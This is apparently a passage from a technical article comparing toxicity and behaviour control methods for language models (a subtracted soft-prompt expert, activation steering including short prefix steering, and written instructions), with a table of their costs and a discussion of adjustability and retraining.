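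Steering may not need to continue for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied activation steering only to the last token of the user's prompt, or to that token and the next four. They call this prefix steering, but it is unrelated to prefix-tuning. They tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of up to 32 billion weights on safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of mathematical answers. The short intervention often kept most of the control and did less harm to accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests than steering the whole answer. It even affected the format of answers that came after long reasoning.

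Written prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering did better on safety and on leaving the box out. Its advantage in leaving the box out may be because the models tend to box their answers, and an instruction alone did not overcome that tendency.

If DetoxiGen could also stop correcting tokens early, it would skip the second pass for the rest of the text. This is promising for refusals, because the first words of a refusal largely determine what follows. It is less promising for ordinary toxicity, since an insult can appear anywhere in a text, even after a polite opening. Zhu and Zhu did not test subtracting an expert's predictions, so someone would have to measure how toxicity changes with the number of corrected tokens.

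The practical differences between the three approaches are:

| | Subtracted soft-prompt expert | Activation steering | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per new token | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Access required | Input vectors and next-token distributions | Internal activations | Text only |
| Readable by a person | No | No | Yes |
| After a model update | Retrain and test | Recompute or retrain the vector, then test | Test |
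| Adjusting the strength | Change α | Change the coefficient | Reword the instruction |

For a chat model that follows instructions, a written instruction is the sensible first choice because it takes the fewest resources and has done better on side effects in recent evaluations. A soft-prompt expert makes more sense for a plain text predictor, or for a style that is easier to show in examples than to describe.

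### Reversible, adjustable and quick to rebuild

Setting α to 0 restores the generator's own distribution, apart from the usual restriction to its most likely tokens. A faulty expert therefore does no lasting damage, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. Activation steering and written instructions are just as easy to undo, so experts have this advantage only over methods that change the weights.

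The operator can also change α between requests or partway through a text, whereas a written instruction has no numeric strength to adjust. A children's forum could run at α = 5 while a historian transcribing hate speech gets α = 0 from the same server. An operator worried about dialect or identity terms could start at α = 1, which has a much looser cutoff and still achieved most of the reduction in toxicity.

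When the definition of harm changes, the operator can collect new examples and train another prompt without changing the model or the other experts. Suppose players on a gaming site begin to use an ordinary word as an insult. The site can label a few hundred messages and train a new expert the same day. Whether the expert works depends on how well the frozen backbone can learn the new usage from context. The site would also need harmless messages containing the same word, to check that the expert had not simply learned to ban it.
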